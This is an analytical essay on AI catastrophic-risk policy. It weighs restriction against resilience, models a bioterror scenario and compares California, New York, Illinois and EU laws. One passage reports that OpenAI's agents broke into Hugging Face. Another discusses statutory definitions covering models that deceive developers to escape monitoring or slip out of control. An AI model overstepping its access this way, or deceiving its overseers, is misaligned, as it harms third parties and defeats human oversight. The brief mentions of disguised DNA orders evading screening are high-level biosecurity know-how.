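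Narayanan and Kapoor would accept some of this. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that governments "can and must" regulate new uses of AI in which mistakes have grave consequences. They treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal and prefer resilience to restrictions on development. They do not try to put probabilities on their own predictions. But they argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. Predicting the harm a policy could do requires the same kind of uncertain forecast as the claims they criticise.

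### A legal duty to take precautions

A government might also be legally required to act. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (*Michigan Journal of International Law*, 2025) that states already have an international obligation to reduce the risk of extinction by AI. They regard precaution as a general principle of international law, so it could bind states without a treaty on AI. They combine it with the right to life, which can require a state to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them. Scientists disagree about how likely extinction is but generally accept that the risk is above zero. Druzin and his co-authors consider that enough for the obligation to apply, given the size of the possible harm.

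The part about the right to life has some support from the United Nations Human Rights Committee, which stated in 2018 that states' duties extend to reasonably foreseeable threats to life. The dispute is partly about whether extinction by AI is reasonably foreseeable. If any risk above zero counted, almost anything would qualify, and a duty to prevent every such risk would be open to Manson's objection.

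The legal status of precaution is less certain. In a 1998 case about hormones in beef, the World Trade Organization's appeal judges declined to decide whether it had become a general principle of law. In 2011, judges at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend towards making it part of customary law. That gives Druzin and his co-authors more support, but it still falls short of what they claim.

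Even if courts accepted the duty, governments would still have to decide how much to do. The best-known statement of the principle, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. A state could accept that wording and still dispute *C* and *r*, arguing that a particular AI law costs too much or achieves too little.

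## Compare restricting AI with making society more resilient

A government that thinks civilisation is fragile can try to prevent the shock or help society withstand it. Both are proactive, and premise 1 supports either. Bostrom and Manheim worry about different kinds of fragility and look to different remedies.

Bostrom considers four ways to protect a world in which one invention could devastate civilisation: restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing people before they act, and governing states globally. He thinks that stopping all invention is unrealistic and would itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would stagnate for ever. He would still discourage a few lines of research, such as cheaper ways to enrich uranium with lasers. The only general remedy he finds for weapons that anyone could make is extremely effective policing. He illustrates this with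 a scheme in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software watches the recordings, and officers intervene when someone behaves suspiciously. He estimates that it would cost 140 dollars per person a year, which is under 1 per cent of world output. He doesn't recommend the scheme. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and that a captured world government might never allow reform, and he leaves open whether the benefits of surveillance and global government outweigh the risks.

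Manheim, who is concerned with accidental failure, recommends investing in technologies that make society more robust, thinking more about what happens when a new technology fails, and running a low-cost, systematic search for hidden weaknesses. His remedies threaten liberty far less than Bostrom's, but they would do little to stop someone from releasing a plague made at home.

Restricting AI makes a large shock less likely, while resilience makes society less likely to collapse if one comes. Suppose the chance of a shock is 10 per cent and the chance that it would cause collapse is 50 per cent, so the overall risk of collapse is 5 per cent. Halving either figure reduces that risk to 2.5 per cent, and halving both reduces it to 1.25 per cent. Whichever programme comes second therefore removes only half as much risk as the first. A government that was sure one of them would work might reasonably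 spend most of its money on the cheaper one. Uncertainty about whether either will work is a better reason to fund both.

Bostrom guesses that if half as many people wanted to destroy civilisation, the danger from easily made weapons would fall by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive such a weapon would be. The same uncertainty limits how much resilience would help. Suppose a weapon could kill anywhere from a million people to eight billion, with each tenfold range equally likely. If society doubled the number of deaths it could suffer without collapsing, the chance of collapse would fall by only about 8 percentage points. A tenfold increase would lower it by about 26 points.

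### Four ways to govern a new technology

Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case for resilience in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They build on the work of two American legal scholars. Marchant and Stevens (2017), in *Resilience*, describe four approaches to governing a technology whose dangers are uncertain:

| Approach | When it takes effect | What it does | Example |
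|---|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | Before harm | Estimates the danger from evidence and reduces it to an acceptable level | A new chemical |
| Precaution | Before harm | Restricts the technology until someone shows that it is safe enough | Modifying a flu virus |
| Liability | After harm | Makes those responsible pay | A self-driving car accident |
| Resilience | After harm, but with preparation beforehand | Limits the damage and speeds recovery | Artificial intelligence |

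Some of their resilience measures concern how governments make decisions, such as laws that expire unless renewed, monitoring of products after sale, and emergency powers. Others are practical, such as stockpiles, backup systems, product recalls and "kill switches" that disable a harmful technology. The shutdown power that the student in The Progressive wanted is a resilience measure by their account.

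Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that risk analysis and precaution suit AI poorly, because nobody can identify its risks reliably before people use it. They think liability is somewhat better, but that courts may struggle to establish what caused a harm. They favour resilience more strongly than their source, Marchant and Stevens, who want to combine risk analysis, precaution, liability and resilience. A summary from the ASU College of Law, where Marchant and Stevens work, states that resilience "cannot and should not replace" risk analysis and precaution entirely.

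Marchant and Stevens also write that the case for precaution is "much stronger" when the likely harm is serious and irreversible, so they apply precaution to modified flu viruses. They favoured resilience for AI because in 2017 its gravest risks seemed "diffuse and distant". Their reason for caution about modified flu viruses would seem to extend to an AI model that could help someone make one.

Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures for AI into four groups:

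1. Protect the foundations of democracy that AI might weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
2. Build the ability to govern AI, through research, technical staff in government, disclosure by developers and international cooperation.
3. Develop defences that help whatever AI turns out to be, such as early-warning systems, accident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, and incentives for defenders to use AI.
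4. Spread AI, and power over it, more widely, through competition, open release of models and several regulators instead of one.

Narayanan and Kapoor call the first three groups "no regret" policies, because these would be useful even if their view of AI were wrong. Most supporters of restriction could accept nearly everything in those groups, and some of it is the process regulation that Casper and colleagues want. The main dispute is over the fourth group. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that spreading AI widely could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. Governments can change course on competition policy or merge their regulators, but they cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

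### Why nonproliferation might fail

Narayanan and Kapoor object to nonproliferation partly on practical grounds. Many organisations have published their methods for training AI, and even the most expensive models cost little by the standards of a large state. Criminals can ignore licensing rules. As training gets cheaper, inspectors would have to watch a growing number of smaller computing centres, so the controls would become increasingly intrusive.

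Their follow-up essay, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2026, compares AI with nuclear weapons. Controlling nuclear weapons took an international agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and it was feasible only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is very hard to make. AI has no equally effective physical bottleneck. Governments also had to build the nuclear controls only once, whereas controls on AI and later digital technologies might need rebuilding every few years.

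Narayanan and Kapoor also call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single point of control. If a thief steals a model or someone finds a much cheaper way to train one, a society that had relied on scarcity would have few other defences. Restriction could also leave fewer companies in the market, so more products would depend on the same model and share its flaws. They compare this with the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Fewer researchers would also have the access needed to study the model's safety.

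This risk of common-cause failure is a serious objection to a licensing system that only two or three companies could satisfy. It is a much weaker objection to a rule that stops a company from publishing one dangerous model while its competitors keep selling access to theirs. More suppliers may also give less protection than they seem to, since Kim and colleagues found that different models often make the same mistakes.

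Another argument for resilience is that harmful and innocent requests to a model often look the same. Someone who asks for a persuasive email may be selling shoes or stealing passwords. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defences where the harm would occur. Email filters and browser warnings, for example, can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or a machine wrote it. This argument is convincing for writing and much of programming, where most uses are innocent, but less so for detailed help with making a virus more contagious, which very few people need for honest work.

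The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives three marks of an "extraordinary" intervention. The intervention restricts an activity because of harm that people expect but have not yet seen. It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a developer whose product a criminal might misuse. It avoids normal democratic procedure, for instance by relying on an emergency order. The more of these marks a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. The essay treats limits on chip exports as modest, while licences for releasing open models would be much more demanding.

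The marks help identify a rushed or unaccountable policy, but they are little help in judging how heavy its burden is. A law requiring DNA suppliers to screen their customers' orders, which Narayanan and Kapoor favour, would have the first two marks, since it would burden honest suppliers and buyers to prevent an attack that has not happened. The law is still reasonable because the burden is small. A supporter of restriction can defend a narrow rule on AI models in the same way.

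The Knight First Amendment Institute essay takes several of its historical examples from computing. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action later undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Software that finds security flaws faster than any person can has also been freely available for years, and defenders have benefited greatly from it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that teenagers brought down leading websites in the early years, and that government help with security might plausibly have reduced the damage. These cases show that restricting a useful technology can be a mistake. They are weaker evidence about catastrophe, because people could repair the computers that worms had infected.

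Timandra Harkness, a British writer and broadcaster, makes a blunter case for resilience in UnHerd (2026). Writing about a British bill to prohibit superintelligent AI, she calls attempts to prevent such systems "futile" and wants governments to strengthen infrastructure instead. She argues that if a fire at one substation can close Heathrow, a superintelligent machine is the least of our worries. She also writes that the Iberian blackout lasted for days, which overstates the fragility, since nearly all the power was back within nineteen hours. She is right that substations should be strengthened, but their weakness is no reason to worry less about superintelligent AI, and if anything gives it easier targets.

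### Resilience on paper and in practice

In the Knight First Amendment Institute follow-up, Narayanan and Kapoor ask why governments have not paid for more resilience if it is so helpful. They answer that resilience needs many bodies to act together: legislators have to provide money, agencies have to share information, and hospitals, schools and utilities have to improve their own defences. American government is bad at this after decades of accumulating procedures and vetoes. Restricting a handful of AI companies is easier, because the president can do much of it alone. They note that even measures both sides support, such as audits and legal protection for safety researchers, had not yet led to concrete federal action.

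*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) adds an economic reason: AI developers, like Manheim's firms, would bear the cost of preparing for failure but share the benefit with everyone else. Developers also like to keep their options open, so they resist committing in advance to what they would do in a crisis.

Anyone comparing AI restrictions with programmes to make society more resilient should compare the restrictions that governments could enforce with the resilience they would fund. Either approach can look hopeless when a realistic version of it is compared with an ideal version of the other, such as leaky rules with fully equipped hospitals, or today's neglected hospitals with a treaty that nobody breaks.

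### Harms that resilience cannot repair

Resilience depends on survivors and enough working institutions, so it can't help after human extinction and would help little against an AI that could overpower a well-prepared world. In the earlier example, making society more resilient did not reduce the 2 percentage points of risk from the most powerful AI. Mengesha, who wants much more attention to crisis response, accepts that prevention is still the better investment against existential risk.

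Attackers also have an advantage that would grow if organisations adopt AI slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. In their Knight First Amendment Institute follow-up, they acknowledge that an attacker need not go through the same adoption process. Hospitals and power companies do, and they need AI to defend themselves. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a criminal could use a new hacking tool within days of its release while a water company was still deciding whether to buy the defensive version. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to help such organisations, but with adoption this slow, the help would probably have to start very early.

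Open release creates a different problem, because some of the tools that Marchant and Stevens recommend stop working after it. A company can recall or switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can do that to copies on thousands of private machines. Open models also benefit resilience, since defenders can study and adapt them and nobody can cut off a user's access. Whether those benefits outweigh losing the ability to recall a model or switch it off probably depends on the capability.

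*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 blog reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that biological weapons are the most concrete catastrophic risk because AI could contribute just by making pathogens easier to design and produce, without acting on its own. The reply claims that leading models already give meaningful help, but the mixed trial results don't clearly support this. It also grants that Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusions about resilience could hold even if its criticism is right, and warns against slowing down defensive work while adversaries advance. Someone can therefore reject the idea that AI is a normal technology and still favour many of the policies Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

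### How much time restriction buys

Even a restriction that eventually fails can be useful if it gives people time to prepare. That time depends partly on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the gap at about four months. AISI put it at four to seven months on hacking tasks. A company can put safeguards on a closed model, but within months anyone may be able to download a model about as capable and remove any safeguards it has.

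Most defences take longer to build than that:

- In March 2017 Microsoft released a repair for a flaw in Windows. The WannaCry attack used the flaw 59 days later and still disrupted about a third of the hospital and health trusts in England, because many computers had not received the repair.
- In 2023 researchers led by Microsoft found that AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that the screening software used by DNA suppliers missed them. Improving the software took about ten months.
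- Regulators first authorised a fully tested COVID-19 vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Governments have since adopted a target of 100 days, which nobody has yet met for a new pandemic virus.
- The American government first issued guidance on screening DNA orders in 2010. Fifteen years later, no federal law required every supplier to follow it.

In four months, a competent security team can repair a flaw it knows about, but developing a new vaccine at the 2020 pace takes longer, and getting a reluctant legislature to act takes much longer. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude in the Knight First Amendment Institute follow-up that if nonproliferation gains only a few months, resilience should be the urgent priority. They also accept that restricting access may help in the short run, and that tests before release could give defenders a head start. So they disagree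 with moderate supporters of restriction mainly about how much effort a few months' delay justifies.

Whether a defence is ready in time depends on when work on it starts. Suppose it takes 12 months to build, and open models trail the leading companies' models by 4 months. If work begins when a leading company first finds the dangerous skill in its model, society will be exposed for 8 months after open models acquire it. A rule delaying open release by 6 months would cut the exposure to 2 months. Starting work 8 months sooner, based on a forecast, would remove the exposure without any rule. But forecasts of specific skills are often wrong, and officials rarely spend money on a danger that no model has yet shown. Delay is most valuable when preparation has already begun and needs a little longer.

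The four-month gap is also an average for general ability, and developers may be able to widen it for particular dangers. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed texts relevant to biological weapons from the data used to train an open model. The model still had little knowledge of the subject after 10,000 steps of further training on it, and its other abilities did not suffer. However, it could use dangerous information that a user included in a prompt. A safeguard like this survives open release, at least for a while, but it widens the gap only if every leading developer of open models adopts it.

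### A biological attack under both programmes

Suppose someone wants to start a pandemic with help from AI. They need a workable plan, materials that probably include synthetic DNA, and enough skill to produce the pathogen. If they release it, other people have to notice the outbreak, slow it down and develop a vaccine. Model safeguards are meant to keep AI from helping with the plan, and screening is meant to catch the attacker's DNA order. Surveillance and vaccines are meant to limit the harm after the release.

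Narayanan and Kapoor count DNA screening as resilience because it doesn't restrict AI. They treat the arrival of a dangerous capability as the "shock", and screening stops that shock from turning into harm. If the shock is the pandemic, screening is prevention. Screening also restricts the sale of DNA, so the argument in biosecurity is partly about whether to restrict that or the use of AI models.

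The earlier example based on Hong and colleagues' trial offers a starting point for comparing the options. It put the chance of a serious attack in a decade at 5 per cent without AI, and at about 13 per cent if AI helps novices as much as the top of the trial's range suggests. Different measures would change the higher figure as follows:

| Measure | Chance of a serious attack in ten years |
|---|---|
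| None | 13% |
| Model safeguards that remove half of AI's extra help | 9% |
| Model safeguards that remove all of it | 5% |
| Screening that stops half of all attempts | 6.5% |
| Screening that stops half, and safeguards that remove half | 4.5% |

Even perfect AI safeguards leave the 5 per cent risk that existed without AI, while screening also works against people who never use AI. In this example, mediocre safeguards and mediocre screening together work slightly better than perfect safeguards alone. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that defences against bioterrorism should not focus narrowly on AI.

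The safeguards also look worse if they only last until open models catch up. If they delay AI's extra help by four months and the rest of the decade is unchanged, the chance of an attack falls by only about a quarter of a percentage point. The delay is valuable only if people use it to improve screening or another lasting defence, or if developers can lengthen it.

Screening can also fail. In a test published in 2024, researchers at MIT placed disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 of them sent the material. If screening stopped only 2 attempts in 38, the chance of an attack in the example would fall from 13 per cent to 12. The researchers were experts trying to avoid detection, and a novice might do worse. But a novice with a capable AI model might do nearly as well, and then the effectiveness of screening would depend partly on the model's safeguards.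 The table leaves out this dependence because it assumes the two measures work independently.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that existing defences against bioterrorism will also be effective against attackers who use AI. This is true in that a supplier can refuse an order whether or not AI helped plan it. But a screen that stops half of all attempts lets through twice as many if the number of attempts doubles. So AI may not change the kind of defence needed, but the defence has to stop a larger share of attempts.

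After a pathogen is released, speed matters most. If infections double every three days, as in the earlier example, detecting the outbreak two weeks sooner would cut the number of infections at the start of the response by a factor of about 25. Routine testing of sewage and arriving air passengers could provide that warning. A vaccine would come much later, and even one ready in 100 days would miss most of an outbreak that grew from a thousand infections to 60 million in 48 days.

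Cruder protection can close that gap. If masks, better ventilation and fewer meetings stretched the doubling time from three days to ten, the same growth would take about 159 days, and a 100-day vaccine would arrive with time to use it. Stocks of good respirators for power engineers, lorry drivers and nurses would also keep food and electricity flowing while everyone else stayed at home. These measures work against natural epidemics too, and they don't depend on knowing in advance which pathogen is coming.

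Surveillance, respirators and vaccines would not be enough against every pathogen. A disease that spread unnoticed for months and then killed most of the people it infected could defeat surveillance and leave too few workers to distribute a vaccine. The worse the pathogen someone has in mind, the more they have to rely on the safeguards and the screening. Someone who expects a disease only somewhat deadlier than COVID-19 can reasonably put more of the budget into respirators and vaccines.

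### Where each programme needs the other

Restricting AI can also produce information that helps others respond to a threat. If an AI company notices a customer repeatedly asking for help with a dangerous virus, it can close the account, but the customer may turn to an open model. DNA suppliers and health agencies could still stop the attack or prepare for it if someone warns them.

Mengesha argues that companies' safety policies neglect this kind of cooperation. The policies state which test results would make a company delay a release or add safeguards, but mostly assume that these precautions will work. They include little about cases that cross boundaries, such as a cyberattack that disables a biological laboratory's safety systems. Companies and officials would be discussing what to do for the first time during a crisis. Mengesha also cites experiments modelled on climate negotiations,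 in which people had to contribute enough money to avoid a shared disaster. Cooperation collapsed when they did not know the threshold for disaster, even though everyone would have gained from cooperating.

The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would publish scenarios, and AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority could look for gaps, for example if every plan assumed that somebody else would warn the hospitals. A company with a good plan might get lighter regulation or access to public computing power, and one that failed to act on its plan might forfeit a bond.

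A registry would cost little compared with most of the measures above, and it doesn't require anyone to agree on the probability of disaster. Its weakest feature is the reward of lighter regulation. A plan is much easier to write than to carry out, so a company might avoid a real restriction just by producing a document. Regular drills would be a better test of whether a company is prepared, and Mengesha does want drills to feed back into the scenarios.

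The pilot study by Mengesha and colleagues suggests which preparations are most widely useful. They ranked government capabilities under several decision rules, including one that favours what helps in the most scenarios without causing much harm and one that counts only measures able to change the outcome by themselves. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. However, mobilising institutions met the test of changing the outcome by itself in only 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing a model already in use met it in 32 per cent. The only capability that the existential scenarios alone required was containment, meaning the ability to isolate models, the computers they run on and the services built on them.

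The figures come from a few raters and cover a fifth of the capabilities, so the exact ranking means little, but the result about containment makes sense. Mobilising institutions helps a society cope with almost any crisis, including a pandemic or a blackout. Containing a model is also a form of resilience, because it responds to something that has already gone wrong, but officials can do it only if they know where the model is running and someone still controls it. A government that wants to be able to contain models in the worst cases therefore has to decide in advance which models developers may release for anyone to download.

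## Check what a given law assumes

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on catastrophic AI risk, and none of them lets officials decide which models a company may release. Supporters still sometimes defend these laws by describing the end of civilisation, and opponents sometimes attack them as if they were bans. A reader who wants to know which premises a law needs can put five questions to its text:

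1. Does it act before or after the harm? A law that acts only afterwards assumes that a late response can still help, which premise 4 denies. A law that acts beforehand needs a reason not to wait, but the reason can be as ordinary as preventing accidents.
2. Who has to prove what? If a developer has to prove that a model is safe, the developer loses whenever the evidence is unclear. That is hard to justify without a substantial chance of a very large shock (premise 2) and damage that nobody could undo (premise 3). If the state has to prove that the developer broke a rule, much weaker premises will do.
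3. Can anyone stop a release? This power matters most when correcting a mistake later would fail. It also works only if somebody can recognise a dangerous model in time, which is part of premise 5.
4. What must developers report, and how fast? Reporting rules assume that warning events happen and leave time to use them, so they don't fit the strongest version of premise 4.
5. Does it pay for resilience? Spending on backup power or hospitals makes most sense if society is fragile (premise 1). A law without such spending may not need civilisation to be fragile at all.

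### Six measures compared

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and a year later signed a milder law, SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) and Illinois's SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) repeat much of SB 53 word for word. The European Union's AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose failures could spread widely.

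The White House accord is not a law. Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

| Measure | Status | Main duties fall on | Incident report due | Maximum penalty | Can officials stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
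| SB 1047, California | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Within 72 hours | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | Yes, through a court |
| SB 53, California | In force since 1 January 2026 | Developers with revenue over $500 million and a model trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | No |
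| RAISE Act, New York | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | As in SB 53 | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| SB 315, Illinois | Takes effect 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | As in SB 53 | As in New York | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Duties since 2 August 2025; fines since 2 August 2026 | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁵ operations, unless they can show the model poses no systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | 3% of world revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, the European Commission |
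| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | The six signatories | No legal deadline | None | No |

SB 1047 would also have covered a model that cost more than $10 million to fine-tune, according to The Verge Today's *California AI safety bill 1047 vetoed Gavin Newsom*.

The Californian and European penalties differ more than the duties. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine for one violation is $1 million in California and $600 million in Europe. A company that would lose more than $1 million by delaying a release might choose to pay the Californian fine, although it would also have to weigh the damage to its reputation and the chance of further violations.

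### A catastrophe in law is fairly small

The three state laws all define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

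A billion dollars is roughly a thousandth of one per cent of the world's annual output. Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilisation is the death of 15 per cent of humanity, which is about 24 million times as many deaths as 50. These laws therefore apply to disasters far smaller than a collapse, and a legislator who thinks civilisation is sturdy can vote for them as ordinary industrial safety law. None of the six measures pays for food reserves, backup power or anything else that would help society through a disaster. SB 53 provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, but only if the legislature funds it.

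The less a law costs, the less its supporters have to assume about the danger. Suppose a reporting law costs ten companies $5 million a year each. It pays for itself if it prevents one $1 billion accident every twenty years. A temporary halt to AI development that cost $100 billion would have to prevent a hundred such accidents, or cut the chance of a $100 trillion loss, nearly a year's world output, by a tenth of a percentage point. Supporters of the reporting law therefore don't have to assume a disaster on the scale that premises 1 to 3 describe, as supporters of the halt do.

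The definition also leaves out some of the dangers that advocates describe. Gradual disempowerment is not a single incident, and neither is the slow erosion that Kasirzadeh fears. A shared misjudgement by many banks' models would probably not be one of the listed kinds. The European definition also covers serious effects on public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole, but this breadth makes it harder to apply.

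### Who has to prove what

SB 1047 came closest to placing the burden of proof on developers. According to the legislative analysis *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025), it would have required developers to write safety protocols before they began training a model, be able to shut the model down, and assess its risks subject to outside audit. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. The Los Angeles Times article *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) notes that the shutdown requirement applied only to models a company directly controlled, so it would not have covered copies other people had downloaded.

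Even under SB 1047, no official would have had to approve a model. The developer would have decided whether the risk was reasonable, and the state would have had to persuade a court that the decision was wrong. A licensing regime that required proof of safety would put the burden of proof on the developer instead. If the evidence about a new model were evenly balanced, the developer could release it under SB 1047 and take the legal risk, but could not under such a licensing regime.

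New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025. The RAISE Act, as passed, prohibited releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which included the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, as National Law Review explains. The governor signed it that December after negotiating changes, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment removed the ban. It also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

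The main remaining duty in all three states is to publish a safety framework and follow it. In the framework, the developer must explain how it decides that a model is dangerous, how it responds, and how it protects the model from theft. But the developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards. The state can fine a developer for violating its framework or misleading the public about it, but not for having a weak one.

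New York and Illinois also forbid a large developer to operate without filing a disclosure statement that lists owners, addresses and people to contact. Neither text lets officials refuse the statement because a model is dangerous, so the requirement does not work as a safety licence. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day.

Illinois added an annual independent audit, which has no equivalent in the other two states, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The auditor sees unredacted documents. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification. That is fair, but the auditor verifies that the developer complied with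 the law and examines its internal controls, and isn't required to certify that a model is safe. A developer that faithfully followed a poor framework could therefore pass.

The European law shifts the burden somewhat further. It presumes that a model above the computing threshold has the capabilities that bring it under the stricter rules, and a developer who disagrees has to argue otherwise. Developers must then test the model, reduce its systemic risks and secure it against theft, but they don't need permission to release it. The Commission can require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but it must justify the intervention, so this power also depends on somebody finding evidence of danger in time.

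The accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for each company, all of which are useful if the companies carry them out. The case for the accord depends on hardly any of the five premises, because a company could have good commercial reasons to do the same things.

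### The reasons lawmakers gave

The sponsors of these laws mostly appealed to premise 4. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and later SB 53, said that people have a history of waiting for technology to do harm and "then wringing our hands", according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. In Illinois, Senator Mary Edly-Allen said her law would put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. Neither statement requires the catastrophe to be irreversible, because preventing a disaster can be worthwhile even if people could recover from it.

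Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, accepted that argument, agreeing with Wiener that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and calling for proactive safeguards. He vetoed the bill because he rejected premise 5, that this particular measure would work at an acceptable cost. He wrote that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and could give the public false confidence when smaller, specialised ones might prove equally dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even if nobody used the model in a risky setting.

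A year later he signed SB 53, which also selects models by the computing power used to train them. His objection to SB 1047 therefore applies to SB 53 as well. The legislature partly concedes this in the law's findings, which state that smaller developers' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The two decisions are consistent if what a law requires matters as much as which models it covers, because a reporting rule applied to the wrong models creates some needless paperwork, while a ban could keep a useful model off the market.

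In June 2025, between the two decisions, experts whom Newsom had asked for advice published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. It warned that powerful AI without proper safeguards could cause severe and in some cases irreversible harm, and argued that policymakers need not wait to observe a harm before acting, since nobody has to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict what it would do. The report recommended transparency, independent assessment, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, but not licences. SB 53's findings cite the report and adopt much of its reasoning. The report treated premise 3 as a serious possibility, but the measures it recommended would be worth having even if every AI disaster were reversible.

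### Reports that come too late

The student's complaint in The Progressive about fifteen-day reports omits California's 24-hour rule for incidents that put people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It is still reasonable for the ordinary deadline. If a harm doubled every three days, it would grow 32-fold in fifteen days but only double in 72 hours.

New York and Illinois also make it harder for a developer to gain time by putting off the conclusion that an incident has occurred. California counts from the day the developer discovers the incident. In Illinois, the 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, and New York has a similar rule. None of these deadlines helps if the developer hasn't noticed any sign of the incident.

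What counts as an incident may be a bigger problem than the deadline. The three state laws list four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- theft of a model, unauthorised access to it or tampering with it, if someone dies or suffers injury as a result
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model, again only if it causes death or injury
- a model's deception of its own developer to escape controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it

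Only the last of these can be a near miss. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, nobody died, and the damage seems to have been far below a billion dollars. California could argue that the agents had deceived OpenAI to escape its controls, but OpenAI could reply that they had deceived nobody at the company, or that the risk of catastrophe was no greater than before. So the companies might lawfully keep quiet about the events that would give governments a usable warning. *The FRONTIER Act*, a bill in Congress from the Office of Rep. Trahan, would remove much of this problem by covering any loss of control of a frontier model, whether or not it hurts anyone.

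The state laws do produce some information that could reveal a problem before any harm occurs. A large developer has to send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models, normally every three months. It also has to publish summaries of its risk assessments by the time it releases a model. California and Illinois bar companies from punishing staff who work on these risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities. New York's amended act has no such protection.

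The student is right that no public body has the power to respond. Officials can pass a report to other agencies or to the legislature, but none of the three laws lets them order a model shut down. Other developers may learn very little, because incident reports are confidential and the states publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. If the first visible harm is already irreversible, an incident report merely records it. Someone who thinks this is the most likely kind of catastrophe should consider these laws inadequate, and has to argue for a power to block releases on the basis of test results.

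### Cost, competition and the wrong hazard

Industry groups mostly attack premise 5. IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* quotes the AI Alliance Association, which argued that developers cannot foresee every harmful use of their products and that the original RAISE Act would create a bureaucracy that distracted them from real safety work. It expected companies to withhold advanced models from New York instead of making them safer. CalChamber (2024), California's main business lobby, said SB 1047 would have stifled innovation. These objections are stronger against a ban on unreasonable risk, which could put a company in court over a wrong forecast, than against a duty to publish the forecast.

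Different state rules can also add to the cost, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork. The rules on catastrophic risk are fairly similar, though, since the states share most definitions and duties. All three states also let a developer follow an equivalent federal reporting standard instead, if the state recognises one. Illinois will accept only a federal standard that also requires independent audits.

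Congress could replace the patchwork of state AI laws, and in March 2026 the Trump administration urged it to override them. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. An earlier executive order also challenged state AI laws, but JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* notes that such an order does not cancel them by itself.

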